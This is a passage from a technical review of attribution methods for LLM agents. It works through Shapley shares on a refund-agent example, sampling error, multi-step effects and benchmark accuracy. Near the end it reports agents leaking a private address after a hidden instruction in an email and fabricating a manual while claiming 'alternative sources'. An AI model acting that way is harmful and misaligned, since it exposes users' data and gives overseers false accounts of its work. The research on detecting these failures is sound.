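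The theorem applies to factors that can change gradually. No prompt lies partway between having the memory and not having it, so continuity means little for prompts. But the suggestion to list the options works well for them. If a company wants refunds at most half the time, deleting either the memory or the policy line would be enough in the first agent. In the second, only deleting the policy line would work, although the shares are the same.

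### Rankings that change with retraining

A 2026 theorem concerns rankings, which may seem safer than percentages. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider what happens when someone trains the same kind of model several times, changing only the random choices made during training. They ask for a ranking of features with three properties:

- *Faithful*: the ranking matches the order of importance in the model.
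- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model that the training could produce.
- *Complete*: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness that makes scores add up.)

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, there is one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. This assumption, called the Rashomon property, is plausible when the features carry almost the same information, because a model can then predict well from either. In a credit model, for example, income and debt-to-income ratio are often strongly correlated.

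The proof takes a few lines. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for every model. But some model relies more on the debt ratio, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found that 68% had feature rankings that were unstable under retraining. For pairs of interchangeable features, two retrained models can rank them in opposite orders up to half the time. A lender that tells rejected applicants the main reason for the decision could therefore give a different reason after retraining its model on the same data.

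But the ranking can change without a large change in the percentages. In one set of simulations with shallow decision trees and a correlation of 0.7 between features, a model used its most-used feature about 1.24 times as often as the others in the group. If credit were proportional to use, two such features would have shares of about 55% and 45%, and retraining could swap them. A reader who saw only the ranking might think that the main cause had changed.

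Caraker and colleagues get a stable ranking by averaging the scores over at least 25 separately trained models, which reduced reversals to below 1%. Interchangeable features tie in the averaged ranking, so it is no longer complete in their sense. The averaged ranking also describes a whole class of models and may not match the specific model in use.

The theorem has little bearing on a claim about one deployed agent. The agent uses one trained model, and a ranking can be faithful and complete for that model without applying to any other. Caraker and colleagues distinguish between explaining one model and explaining what a class of models tends to learn, and they say their result does not cover a procedure that always produces the same model. Their scores also measure a feature's overall importance in a model, not its influence on one decision. The theorem is relevant if the developer retrains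 the model and someone assumes that the old ranking still holds, or if an auditor wants to draw a conclusion about all agents of a certain kind.

Caraker and colleagues say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is a mistake, since SHAP values and integrated gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues instead proved a limit on what a tester can infer from scores that have both.

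### Are real agents simpler than the worst case?

Defenders of attribution can reply that the theorems depend on unusual models. A guarantee for every possible model must cover erratic ones, but an agent in commercial use may be far more regular. If most agents respond to late parcels as agent A does, a high score for the delay will usually mean that a longer delay increases the chance of a refund.

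*What Semivalues Cannot See* gives this reply some support. It measures how much of a table's structure semivalues can capture, on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard examples from game theory score between 0.90 and 1.00, while a random table scores 0.089. The paper suggests that this explains why Shapley values have worked well in practice despite their theoretical limits. But those examples are textbook cases with regular rules, so their scores don't show how an LLM agent would score.

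*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how simple a model has to be for an explanation of its prediction to be informative. Suppose a user knows which class the model belongs to and has seen its prediction for one input. The paper calls an explanation informative if it makes the set of models the user still considers possible less complex, as measured by how well models in the set can fit random labels.

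By this definition, SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, and its depth is the number of questions on the longest route. A deep enough tree can match the required SHAP values for one input and still make almost any predictions for other inputs. SHAP values become informative if the user knows that the tree's depth is limited, and gradients become informative if the user knows that the model's slope is limited and can't change too quickly.

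This definition is demanding because an explanation of one decision counts as informative only if it reveals something about other inputs. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative even for a sum of separate deep trees, one for each feature. Yet SHAP correctly gives each tree's contribution to the prediction, relative to that tree's average. A score can therefore be an exact account of one decision and still be uninformative in their sense. This is a real limitation for an auditor who wants to know how the model treats other people, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to divide up one prediction.

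Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP is informative for functions that are constant within the cells of a known grid. This is probably the closest case in their paper to a table of factors that are present or absent. The result is consistent with the comparison of the two refund agents, where the shares ruled out some tables but did not determine the effect of deleting the memory.

The defenders' reply is weakest when the party that builds the agent also benefits from a particular explanation. Günther and colleagues cite studies in which dishonest providers manipulated explanations, and another showing that developers could build a model whose explanations always looked harmless. A court or regulator can't assume that such a party's model is typical. Even without dishonesty, results were close to guessing on the networks that Bilodeau and colleagues trained on real data. So anyone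 who uses a score to predict behaviour has to show that the agent is regular enough.

An assumption about the agent's structure can give the shares a definite meaning. Suppose we know that the effects of the memory and the policy line add up in log-odds, without interacting. A reader who knows their log-odds shares (34% for the memory and 66% for the policy line) and the probabilities for the empty prompt (0.01) and the full prompt (0.917) can then work out the rest of the refund table: 0.10 with only the memory and 0.50 with only the policy line.

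For the second agent, the same calculation would give a 10% chance of a refund with only the memory, but the actual figure is 50%. A tester can discover the error by deleting the policy line and measuring the probability of a refund. That measurement also gives the effect of the deletion, which no reader could learn from the shares alone.

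## What randomness and multi-step action do to the numbers

A tester who deletes the policy line and reruns the agent sees only one outcome, a refund or a refusal. A language model picks each token at random, with some tokens more likely than others, so the same prompt can lead to a refund in one run and a refusal in the next. To estimate the probabilities in the refund table, the tester has to run each version of the prompt many times and count the refunds.

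Testers can reduce this variation by setting the model's *temperature* to zero, which makes it pick the most likely token every time, but some variation remains. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a test by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 replies to one prompt at temperature zero included 80 different texts, because the model's arithmetic changed slightly with the load on the server. Setting the temperature to zero also changes the agent being tested. If the refund agent always took the more likely action, it would refuse in the first two rows of the table and give a refund in the fourth. The memory's share would then be 0% or 50%, depending on which action the agent took in the third row, where the two are tied.

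### Why the shares may not add up

Naudot and colleagues asked which of Shapley's axioms still hold if a program draws a fresh reply each time it uses the value of a combination. Their method, llmSHAP, loses completeness, the guarantee that the credits add up to the total effect. The program uses the probability of a refund with only the policy line twice, first subtracting it to get the memory's credit and then adding it to get the policy line's credit. The two figures cancel only if they are the same, and fresh samples seldom match exactly. Suppose 100 runs with only the policy line produce 46 refunds the first time and 54 the second. Even if every other estimate is perfect, the two credits add up to 95 points, when the total effect is 91.

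Symmetry and the null player axiom still hold, but only when the measured values meet their conditions exactly. A factor gets zero credit if adding it never changes the measured value. That rarely happens with sampled replies, even for a factor that the agent ignores. For example, an agent might give 53 refunds in 100 runs with an irrelevant label and 48 in 100 runs without it, and the label would then get some credit.

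llmSHAP can restore completeness by storing one answer for each combination and reusing it. The stored answers are still random, though. Suppose a program runs each of the four refund prompts once and stores the results. About nine times in ten, the full prompt leads to a refund and the empty one doesn't. In those cases the memory's share is 0% with a probability of 45%, 50% with a probability of 50%, and 100% with a probability of 5%. The shares always add up to 100%, but the memory never gets 28%.

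Naudot and colleagues warn that storing answers can give users a "distorted impression" of how variable the model is. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool for rerunning agents from a chosen step. Shah does not reuse stored values because doing so would remove the variation from the calculation, and the tool would report "false confidence". A tester can avoid both problems by storing the average of many runs for each combination and reporting a margin of error based on the number of runs.

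Naudot and colleagues tried their methods on GPT-4.1 mini, which had to name a patient's likely disease from a list of four to ten symptoms. They scored each reply by its similarity to the reply with all symptoms listed. They used Shapley values from freshly drawn replies as the standard. Values from stored replies stayed closest to it, while leave-one-out effects fluctuated with the number of symptoms. A compromise that tested combinations of only three neighbouring symptoms at a time fell in between. But the standard was a noisy estimate, and the comparison (by cosine similarity) ignored the overall size of the scores. The experiment supports storing replies to save time, but it doesn't show that any symptom's percentage was accurate.

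### How many runs a percentage needs

If a tester estimates a probability p from n runs, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(p(1−p)/n). With 100 runs per row, the standard errors for the four probabilities in the refund table (0.01, 0.10, 0.50 and 11/12) are 1.0, 3.0, 5.0 and 2.8 percentage points. The memory's Shapley share is

(p_memory − p_neither + p_both − p_policy) / 2(p_both − p_neither)

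Combining the four errors gives the memory's 28% share a standard error of 3.3 points. Its 95% margin is therefore about 6 points either way, so the tester can say only that the share is probably between 22% and 34%. About 70% of the variance comes from the row with only the policy line, because a probability of one half is the hardest to estimate precisely. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 4,200 runs per row.

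Measuring the share takes far more runs when the total effect is small. In the agent whose probabilities are 0.5000, 0.5028, 0.5072 and 0.5100, the memory's share is also 28%, but the total effect is only one percentage point. A tester would need about 1.4 million runs per row to get the same 6-point margin on that share. With 100 runs per row, chance would typically move the estimated total effect by 7 points, so the calculated share could be almost anything.

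The number of combinations doubles with each factor.

| Factors | Combinations | Runs at 100 per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 400 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 105 million |

Programs usually handle long lists of factors by testing a random selection of combinations, which adds a second source of error. Measuring leave-one-out effects for 20 factors takes only 21 versions of the prompt, or 2,100 runs at 100 per version. More runs narrow the margin of error but not the attribution bounds of 10% to 46%.

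### Which replies count as the same decision

The tester has to decide what counts as a refund before counting them. The agent might refund half the price, or promise a refund and never call the payment tool. Shah prefers outcomes that a fixed rule can check, such as whether the agent called the refund tool, because a language model acting as judge adds its own random errors.

Some tools define the decision as an exact text. *LLM Attribution Classes*, part of the Captum software library for explaining models, uses the log-probability of a target text by default. As with ContextCite, a program can read that text's probability from the model without repeated runs, but the score reflects the wording as well as the action.

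Suppose the agent wrote, "As with your last order, I've refunded you in full." When it gives a refund, it uses exactly these words 20% of the time with the memory and 1% without it. Suppose also that a program scores how similar other replies are to this one. Refunds score 0.2 higher than refusals, and any reply written with the memory scores another 0.05 because it mentions earlier orders. The memory's Shapley shares are then as follows.

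| What the outcome measure counts | Memory's share |
|---|---|
| Any refund | 28% |
| Average similarity to the original reply | 44% |
| The exact original wording | 54% |

All three figures are correct for the same agent. The memory gets more credit in the lower rows because it affects how the agent writes about a refund as well as whether it gives one. On Captum's log-probability scale, the memory gets 32% for any refund and 59% for the exact wording. A customer who disputes a decision presumably cares about the refund, not the phrasing, so the first row is the relevant one.

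### A memory that works through a later step

So far both factors have been in the prompt from the start. But an agent often finds its own information, and one factor can lead it to another. Suppose the policy line is in a company file, and the agent opens the file only if it has the memory of past refunds. The refund table still gives the probability of a refund for each combination of texts the agent has seen. In the recorded run, the agent had the memory, looked up the policy and gave a refund.

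A tester can now delete the memory in two ways. If the tester keeps the later steps as they were, the policy line stays in the history and the probability of a refund falls from 92% to 50%, so the memory's *direct effect* is 42 points. If the tester instead reruns the agent without the memory, the agent never opens the file and the probability falls to 1%, so the *total effect* is 91 points. The 49-point difference between the two is the *indirect effect*, which reaches the decision through the lookup.

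Such effects can be large in practice. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One passage named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The passage alone didn't answer the question, but without it the agent wouldn't have known whom to search for.

To measure how common this is, they had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answer 1,000 HotpotQA questions by searching Wikipedia. For each document the agent had read, they deleted it and reran the search from that point, which gave 23,322 comparisons. They scored a document's value to the search by its combined effects on the final answer, the quality of the next query and the number of turns. This value had almost no correlation (−0.026) with how much the document helped a model that read it on its own. About 36% of the documents helped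 the search but not the separate reader. That figure may be too high, because any net improvement counted, however small, and reruns can differ by chance. The figure was 27% with another measure of how useful a document was on its own.

Keeping the later steps fixed can create a history that the agent would hardly ever produce. In the refund example, the agent would have read a file it had no reason to open. Runs can also diverge quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports that when researchers removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options, the original and changed runs picked the same action at the next step only 28% of the time. Mahale recommends reporting how likely the agent would be to take the fixed steps after the change, and treating the direct effect with caution if that probability is low.

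The direct and indirect effects can also oppose each other. Mahale gives the example of a retrieved document that supports approving an application but also causes a later check to raise a flag. In the paper's numerical example, a step has a direct effect of −0.10 and an indirect effect of +0.40, for a total of +0.30, so the indirect path's share of the total is 133%.

Experimenters can sometimes separate the paths without fixing the later steps. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) studies conversations in which a model's mistake can spread through its stored memory or through the user's next question. In its experiment, the part that updates the memory and the part that generates the next question each received either the correct or the mistaken reply. The four combinations produced four conversations, which then continued normally. A tester could do the same with the refund agent by letting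 one version of the prompt determine whether the agent opens the file and another determine the final decision.

### Replaying a single run

Comparing many runs that include the memory with many that don't gives a sound estimate of the total effect. Comparing new runs with one recorded run can mislead, as Mahale shows with an artificial chain of four steps. The second step retrieves either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The fourth copies that value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of these two steps' values, and the first and third steps affect nothing. In the recorded run, the outcome was 1.

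If a tester redraws the useless first step and reruns everything after it, the expected outcome falls to 0.5, because this also redraws the retrieval. Redrawing only the retrieval and what follows it has the same effect. If these effects were converted to shares, the useless step and the retrieval would each get 45%.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) corrects for this with a placebo. It repeats the agent's original action at the same step, reruns the later steps, and compares the result with that of the changed action. In Mahale's chain, both useless steps would score zero with this comparison.

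Mahale's own method reuses the random numbers from the recorded run. The useless steps then score exactly zero, and the retrieval keeps its effect of 0.5. But a score of zero doesn't prove a step is useless. In one run out of ten, the last step reverses the retrieved value, and the retrieval's direct and indirect effects cancel exactly.

Probabilities can't show whether a particular refund would have happened without the memory. Reusing the same random numbers without the memory gives an answer, but that answer depends partly on how the software turns random numbers into tokens. Mahale simulated two sets of token probabilities that overlapped by 82%, using a vocabulary of 32 tokens. One way of matching the draws led to the same token 82% of the time, and two others did so 41% and 9% of the time. For the original refund agent, with both factors in the prompt, the four probabilities imply only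 that between 5/11 and 6/11 of its refunds (45% to 55%) needed the memory.

Such a replay requires a detailed enough record of the run. Mahale notes that since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has given people affected by certain high-risk AI decisions a right to an explanation. The duty to keep logs for those systems doesn't apply until December 2027, and the Act sets no minimum content for most of those systems' logs.

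### Putting the factors in causal order

The ordinary Shapley value averages over all orders, including the one where the policy line comes before the memory. If the agent looks up the policy only because of the memory, that order never occurs. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1992 variant by Faigle and Kern that averages only over causally possible orders, as the proposal by Frye, Feige and Rowat does. With the memory always first, the memory gets the 9 points it adds alone, or 10% of the total effect. The policy line gets the other 90%, including the whole interaction.

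The causal order doesn't determine whether the agent can open the file once the memory is added. The calculation above keeps the file closed until the policy line is added. If the agent can open the file as soon as it has the memory, the probability rises from 1% to 92% in one step, and the memory gets 100% of the influence.

Weitze makes the same distinction for Shapley values that average over both orders. An *exogenous* version sets each cause independently, and an *endogenous* version lets the second cause respond to the first. The table shows the four rules applied to the agent that looks up its policy.

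| Orders | Does the lookup respond to the memory? | Memory's share | Policy line's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | No | 28% | 72% |
| Both | Yes | 55% | 45% |
| Memory first | No | 10% | 90% |
| Memory first | Yes | 100% | 0% |

Weitze explains that an indirect effect can reasonably be attributed to either cause, because the memory started the chain of events and the policy line acted on the decision. The 49 points that the policy line adds by itself now also depend on the memory, so they become part of the joint effect. The memory's attribution bounds widen from 10%–46% to 10%–100%.

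*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) handles runs with many steps by reusing a recorded step when its inputs match the original run and sampling a new one when they don't. This avoids unnecessary randomness and lets later steps respond to real changes, but the analyst still has to choose which default actions to compare the agent's actions with.

Lee and colleagues add weights for factors that have no fixed order, intended to reflect considerations such as trust or legal risk. A factor with a higher weight tends to come later, so its score reflects what it adds to the others. If both texts are in the refund prompt from the start and the memory has three times the policy line's weight, the memory comes last in 75% of orders and its share rises from 28% to 37%. They recommend varying the weights to see which scores are unstable. For the refund agent, this would move the memory's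 share across the whole range from 10% to 46%.

### Removing members of a team

Developers of systems that divide a task among several agents want to know how much each agent contributes. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in teams of four or five specialised agents, with some teams led by an additional coordinating agent. The tasks included planning, office work, research and programming.

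Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values gave fairly similar rankings of the agents, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 depending on how the researchers changed the agents. An earlier version of the study, *Agent That Matters*, found that leave-one-out was also a reliable substitute for Banzhaf values in a programming team with a fixed hierarchy. Leave-one-out is also much cheaper. In one comparison on research tasks, it cost about $809, while Shapley values cost about $3,625.

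Much of the agreement between leave-one-out and Shapley values comes from agents the team can't do without. If only one agent can write code, every team without it fails, and both methods rank it highly. When Lu and colleagues kept such agents in every team, the correlation for the other agents fell by 0.11 on average. Agreement was poorest in the office tasks (0.10 to 0.50), where two agents had the same role and leave-one-out missed contributions that Shapley values counted, as with the duplicate memories in *MeClear*. Even where leave-one-out finds the most important agent, it can't replace the Shapley percentages.

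An agent's importance also depended on the outcome measure. Lu and colleagues replaced the model behind one agent at a time in a medical team of agents. The ranking of agents by their contribution to correct diagnoses was nearly the reverse of their ranking for ethical reasoning. Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but improved the ethics score more than any other replacement did.

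Rerunning a team of agents takes a lot of compute, so some researchers instead ask a language model to estimate how the result would change if an agent were absent. Lu and colleagues gave judge models the team's conversation and compared their estimates with the results of actually removing agents. In planning teams with a coordinator, GPT-5 mini's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the real results, but an R² of −9.63. The judge got much of the order right, but its estimates of size were too inaccurate to support percentages.

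A likely reason is that the conversation still contains everything the agent caused the others to do. A judge can disregard the agent's own messages, but it can only estimate what the other agents would have written without them. The same problem arises if a tester adds "Ignore the memory of past refunds" to the refund agent's prompt. The memory is still there, any file the agent opened because of it may still be in the history, and the new instruction can itself affect the decision.

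## How accurate attribution has been for language models and agents

To test how accurate an attribution method is, researchers need a right answer to compare its output with. For language models, they have used the measured effects of deleting text, causes they planted in the prompt, and the judgments of human readers. These answers can disagree, and a method that finds the most influential sentence may still give it the wrong percentage.

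### What can serve as the right answer

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* calls an attribution faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance. If the score for the refund agent's memory is 42 points and the tolerance is 5, a measured drop of 37 to 47 points would confirm the score. The definition also requires that the model be able to handle the changes. Deleting text and rerunning the model can test a prediction about deletion, but not a share such as 28%.

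Measured effects also contain errors. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) examines a common way to find out which token made a model's answer right or wrong. The tester cuts the model's output at that token, substitutes another, lets the model continue, and compares the final answers. Published methods paste the first part of the output back in as a new prompt, on the assumption that this restores the model's internal state. Matteson tested three models at points where two tokens were almost equally likely. Even when the program restored the state exactly, two identical replays gave different estimates of the token's credit in 9% to 23% of cases. Pasting the text back in raised the rate of changed estimates by 14 to 28 percentage points. A single replay is therefore a poor standard for judging an attribution method.

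If a model doesn't reveal its probabilities, testers have to compare the wording of its replies. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) did this with short biographies. It removed the sentences that each method had selected, and a second model judged whether the new text still implied the original output sentence. Removal had only a limited effect for every method, because the models could write plausible text from what they had learned in training. On another measure, methods that match words did better because that measure gives higher scores for shared wording.

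An experimenter who plants a cause knows in advance what the attribution method should find. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, for example, tested ContextCite by hiding malicious instructions in documents. If nothing else in the prompt matters, the planted text should get nearly 100% of the credit. But if the planted text works jointly with the rest of the prompt, the experimenter doesn't know whether its share should be 10% or 46%. Plunkett and colleagues did know the exact weights in their models because they had trained them in, but they used those weights to test the models' own reports.

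Human labels mark the sentences that readers consider important. *Sentence-Level Attribution* treats agreement with these labels as a test of whether an attribution is plausible, which is separate from whether the sentence influenced the output. Readers can tell which sentence supports an answer, but they can't see which one the model used.

### Finding the sentences that matter

Liu and colleagues developed AttriBoT in 2024 to make leave-one-out effects cheaper to estimate for large models. It takes several shortcuts:

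- It stores the model's intermediate results for the text before each deletion, so that the model doesn't compute them again.
- It deletes whole paragraphs first and tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered.
- It measures the deletions on a smaller model from the same family, using the large model's reply.

Liu and colleagues tested combinations of these shortcuts on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, with questions about Wikipedia articles and research papers. They used a statistical test to identify the sources with unusually large exact leave-one-out effects on the large model, then scored each shortcut by how highly it ranked those sources. AttriBoT could be more than 300 times faster than exact measurement and still recover these sources better than earlier methods did. On HotpotQA, the effects measured on an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those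 of the 70-billion-parameter model, and the correlation was 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter model.

They also compared the rankings with human labels. A 300-fold speed-up lowered agreement with the labels by only 10%, less than it lowered agreement with the large model's own effects. A method can therefore become less accurate about the model while still choosing the sentences people expect.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found a way to explain a new reply without any deletions. A language model's attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. The model has many sets of these weights, called heads, and a simple average over the heads is an unreliable guide to influence. Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head:

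score of a source = Σ θ_h × (attention that head h gives to the source)

The coefficients θ_h are the values that best predicted the effects of 32 random deletions in each of 2,000 training examples. Learning them takes about 64,000 runs, but this is done only once for each model. Attributing a new reply then takes less than half the time of a single run.

"Learning to Attribute with Attention" tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of several datasets. It measured how much removing the five highest-scoring sources lowered the reply's probability, and calculated the linear datamodeling score, which checks whether the attribution scores correctly rank random removals by their effect. AT2 did about as well as a formula fitted separately to each example using many deletions. It also worked when the sources were a reasoning model's own earlier thoughts. Keeping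 only the highest-scoring passages in HotpotQA prompts improved the models' answers. These results show that AT2 finds influential text and ranks removals well, but none of them depends on the percentage that a source receives.

Influence can also pass through the model's own reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) builds a graph to trace that influence through the intermediate steps. The tests altered parts of the prompt in order of their scores and measured how the output changed. On 500 examples with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, adding the graph to existing methods improved the result in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. These tests mainly check how the scores rank the parts of the prompt, so a better result doesn't mean the scores are close to the correct size.

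### A guarantee for the size of each deletion

Unlike these methods, the algorithm in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (November 2026) has a proven limit on its errors. It estimates the leave-one-out effect of every part of a prompt if the model satisfies a condition called *stability*.

Suppose each part of the prompt has a dial w that goes from 0, where the part is fully present, to 1, where it is absent. The logarithm of the reply's probability is then a function of all the dials, and one can write it as a Taylor series around the full prompt. The first-degree terms describe what happens when someone turns each dial slightly. Terms of higher degree describe how those effects change as the dials turn further or several turn together. Stability means that the overall size of the terms of degree r satisfies

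‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ for every B > 0

where α(B) doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. The terms must therefore shrink very quickly as the degree rises, and the model's total sensitivity must stay limited however long the prompt is.

The algorithm gets all the first-degree terms from the gradient, which a program can compute for every part at once. It estimates the higher terms by testing how the gradient changes in random directions, then takes exact measurements of the few parts whose estimates are least certain. With a probability of 99%, every estimate has an error of at most a constant times ε. The number of evaluations grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε, regardless of how many parts the prompt has. The paper also proves that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can reach this accuracy with substantially fewer evaluations.

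The only experiment on a language model used one prompt with 12 short passages. One passage described a ceramic coating that turns blue when heated, and Llama-3.2-1B had to name the colour. Deleting that passage lowered the probability of the reply more than deleting any other. The program measured that passage's effect exactly and estimated the other eleven. The terms shrank from the first degree to the fourth, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less between trials than those of an earlier technique.

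The paper calls these experiments "extremely minimal" and notes that deleting 12 passages one at a time may be faster. It also checked the shrinking terms only with the decisive passage in the prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about abrupt changes caused by a decisive memory.

The guarantee covers the size of an effect, not just its rank, but it applies to each deletion separately. If an analyst converts the effects into percentages of their sum, small errors can accumulate. With 1,000 sentences and an error of 0.01 in each, the sum could be wrong by 10, while the memory and the policy line together raise the logarithm of the refund probability by only 4.5.

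### Tests on agents

Qian and colleagues give the example of an agent that refunds a customer who only asked about a late parcel. The decision contains no obvious error but still needs explaining. Their method first looks for the influential step in the agent's history, then for the influential sentence within that step.

To find the step, the program reveals the history to the model one step at a time and records how much each step raises the log-probability of the action the agent took. These gains add up to the total change, so an analyst could convert them into shares, but the shares would depend on the order of the texts. With the probabilities in the refund table, the memory gets 51% if it comes before the policy line and 13% if it comes after.

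To find the sentence, the program adds two measures. One is the fall in log-probability when the sentence is missing, and the other is how well the sentence supports the action by itself. The log-probability for the full text cancels out, which leaves

score = log p(action, given only this sentence) − log p(action, given everything else)

If we treat the memory and the policy line as the two sentences, their scores are −1.6 and +1.6. The policy line correctly ranks first, but the scores add up to zero, so they can't be shares of a total.

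Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight recorded runs of an agent that used Llama-3.1-70B. The refund was not among them, and the most similar case was a financial assistant that recommended a $1,000 chair despite instructions to be extremely frugal. Earlier, the user had ignored its advice, bought an expensive laptop and said the laptop had paid for itself. The method gave its highest scores to that message, especially a sentence about earning $800. In another run, an agent leaked a private address after reading an email with a hidden instruction, and the instruction scored highest. In a third, an agent that couldn't find a report wrote a manual anyway and claimed to have used "alternative sources". The method traced the manual to details in the user's request.

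Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and only sentences that all five marked counted as correct. The method's top sentence was correct 94% of the time, compared with 81% for both leave-one-out effects and ContextCite. These percentages match 15 and 13 successes out of 16, so the difference is probably too small to be reliable. Leave-one-out measures the effect of deletion directly, so its lower score means only that the sentence whose deletion mattered most was sometimes not one that all five people had marked.

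Most earlier research on agents focused instead on where a failed run went wrong. In benchmarks for this task, a language model typically reads the record of the run and names the agent or step responsible. Qian and colleagues cite *Who & When*, a benchmark covering teams of agents, on which general-purpose models struggled to identify the exact step. Other researchers have since trained smaller models specifically for this task.

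Even a perfect score on a benchmark for naming the step that caused a failure wouldn't validate a percentage of influence. Naming one step is reasonable when a run contains one clear mistake. But if a wrong refund required both a misleading memory and a badly worded policy, naming either one leaves out a necessary cause.

### How much credit goes to irrelevant text

The experiments described so far tested whether a method finds the top source, ranks sources or removals correctly, or predicts a single deletion. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the size of the shares. They hid a sentence with an invented password in a long irrelevant text and asked a model, usually Llama-2-7B, for the password. A correct method would give all the credit to the system prompt, the password sentence and the question combined. They measured how much of the total score these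 parts received from seven attribution methods, including AT2 and a version of Shapley values for tokens.

Even short irrelevant text got more than half of the credit. Accuracy fell steeply in prompts of more than about 1,000 tokens, and beyond 2,000 several methods did little better than giving every token the same score. In prompts of 10,000 tokens, the irrelevant text could get more than 90% of the credit. Much of the misplaced credit went to punctuation and common words such as "the".

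AT2 can do badly here and well in its own tests because a good ranking doesn't guarantee accurate shares. Suppose a method gives each of 50 relevant tokens a score of 40, and each of 4,000 irrelevant tokens a score of 1. Every relevant token outranks every irrelevant one, but the relevant tokens get only a third of the total. The same problem would arise for an agent with a long history, since thousands of tiny scores can add up to more than the scores of the few relevant tokens.

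Zhang and colleagues assume that the irrelevant text has no influence. It might slightly change the model's confidence, but hardly enough to justify 90% of the credit. Their measure also combines all the relevant parts, so a method that gave all the credit to the question and none to the password would get a perfect score. Their own method, which adjusts the attention each token receives to make the answer as probable as possible, was 10% to 30% more accurate on this test.

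The experiment gives good evidence that several methods produce badly inflated shares for text that should get almost nothing. It doesn't test whether a method can correctly report an intermediate share, such as 28% for one of two interacting factors.

### When separate effects add up

If separate effects add up, there is no joint effect to divide. Liu and colleagues found some evidence that they do add up, using Llama 70B on HotpotQA. The sum of the effects of deleting each sentence in a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of deleting the whole paragraph. This justifies AttriBoT's shortcut of testing paragraphs first. But the correlation would also be high if the sums were consistently too small, and most HotpotQA paragraphs are irrelevant, so the sum and the whole-paragraph effect should both usually be close to zero.

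Redundant text is a likely exception, as with the duplicate memories in *MeClear*. The forum discussion *shapley value attribution in chain of thought* covers the same problem with numbers that recur in a model's written reasoning. One suggestion there is to replace a number and all its later repetitions together.

The November 2026 version of *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) measures in detail how small prompt edits interact when language models stand in for customers in market research. In the main example, a model chooses between Flight A ($200, 5 hours) and Flight B ($350, 2 hours), and the outcome measure is the log-odds of choosing A. Mohammadi wrote ten edits that shouldn't affect the choice, such as changing "costs" to "is priced at" or adding a blank line, and tested every combination of them.

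For Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, the effects of making each of the ten edits alone add up to a change of +2.0 in the log-odds, but making all ten together changed the log-odds by only +0.5. Measured from the fully edited question, the ten individual effects add up to about −0.4. The first sum is four times too large, and the second has the wrong sign. Raising the price of Flight A by $150 had a more consistent effect, −3.25 with the original wording and −2.50 with all ten edits.

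The effect of a single word can also depend on the wording around it. Inserting "only" before "$200" raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing Flight A from 44% to 53%. Mohammadi repeated the insertion in all 1,024 versions of the question. The word raised the probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. The original measurement was correct for that prompt, but it didn't describe how the model generally responds to "only".

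These results suggest that adding up separate effects may be adequate for sentences in factual articles, where usually only a few sentences matter, and much less adequate for small changes of wording. Consistent with this, Butler and colleagues made better predictions when they modelled interactions. None of these studies measured how often the separate effects of an agent's memories, tools and instructions add up to their combined effect.

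### The token noise finding

The first version of Mohammadi's *Explaining Large Language Models Decisions Using Shapley Values* (2024) used Shapley values to estimate how much each part of a prompt influenced models' decisions in a choice experiment and a study of cognitive biases. It reported that tokens with very little information had a disproportionate influence, an effect it called *token noise*. The models may really be oversensitive to trivial wording, or the Shapley values may be a poor measure of influence.

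The 2026 version tests four newer open models: Qwen 3.8 27B, Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B. It contains strong evidence that models are oversensitive, some of which doesn't involve Shapley values. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing Flight A from 44% to 53%, making Flight A its more likely answer. Adding five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability from 92% to 59%. Mohammadi read these probabilities directly from the models, so they don't reflect chance differences between sampled replies.

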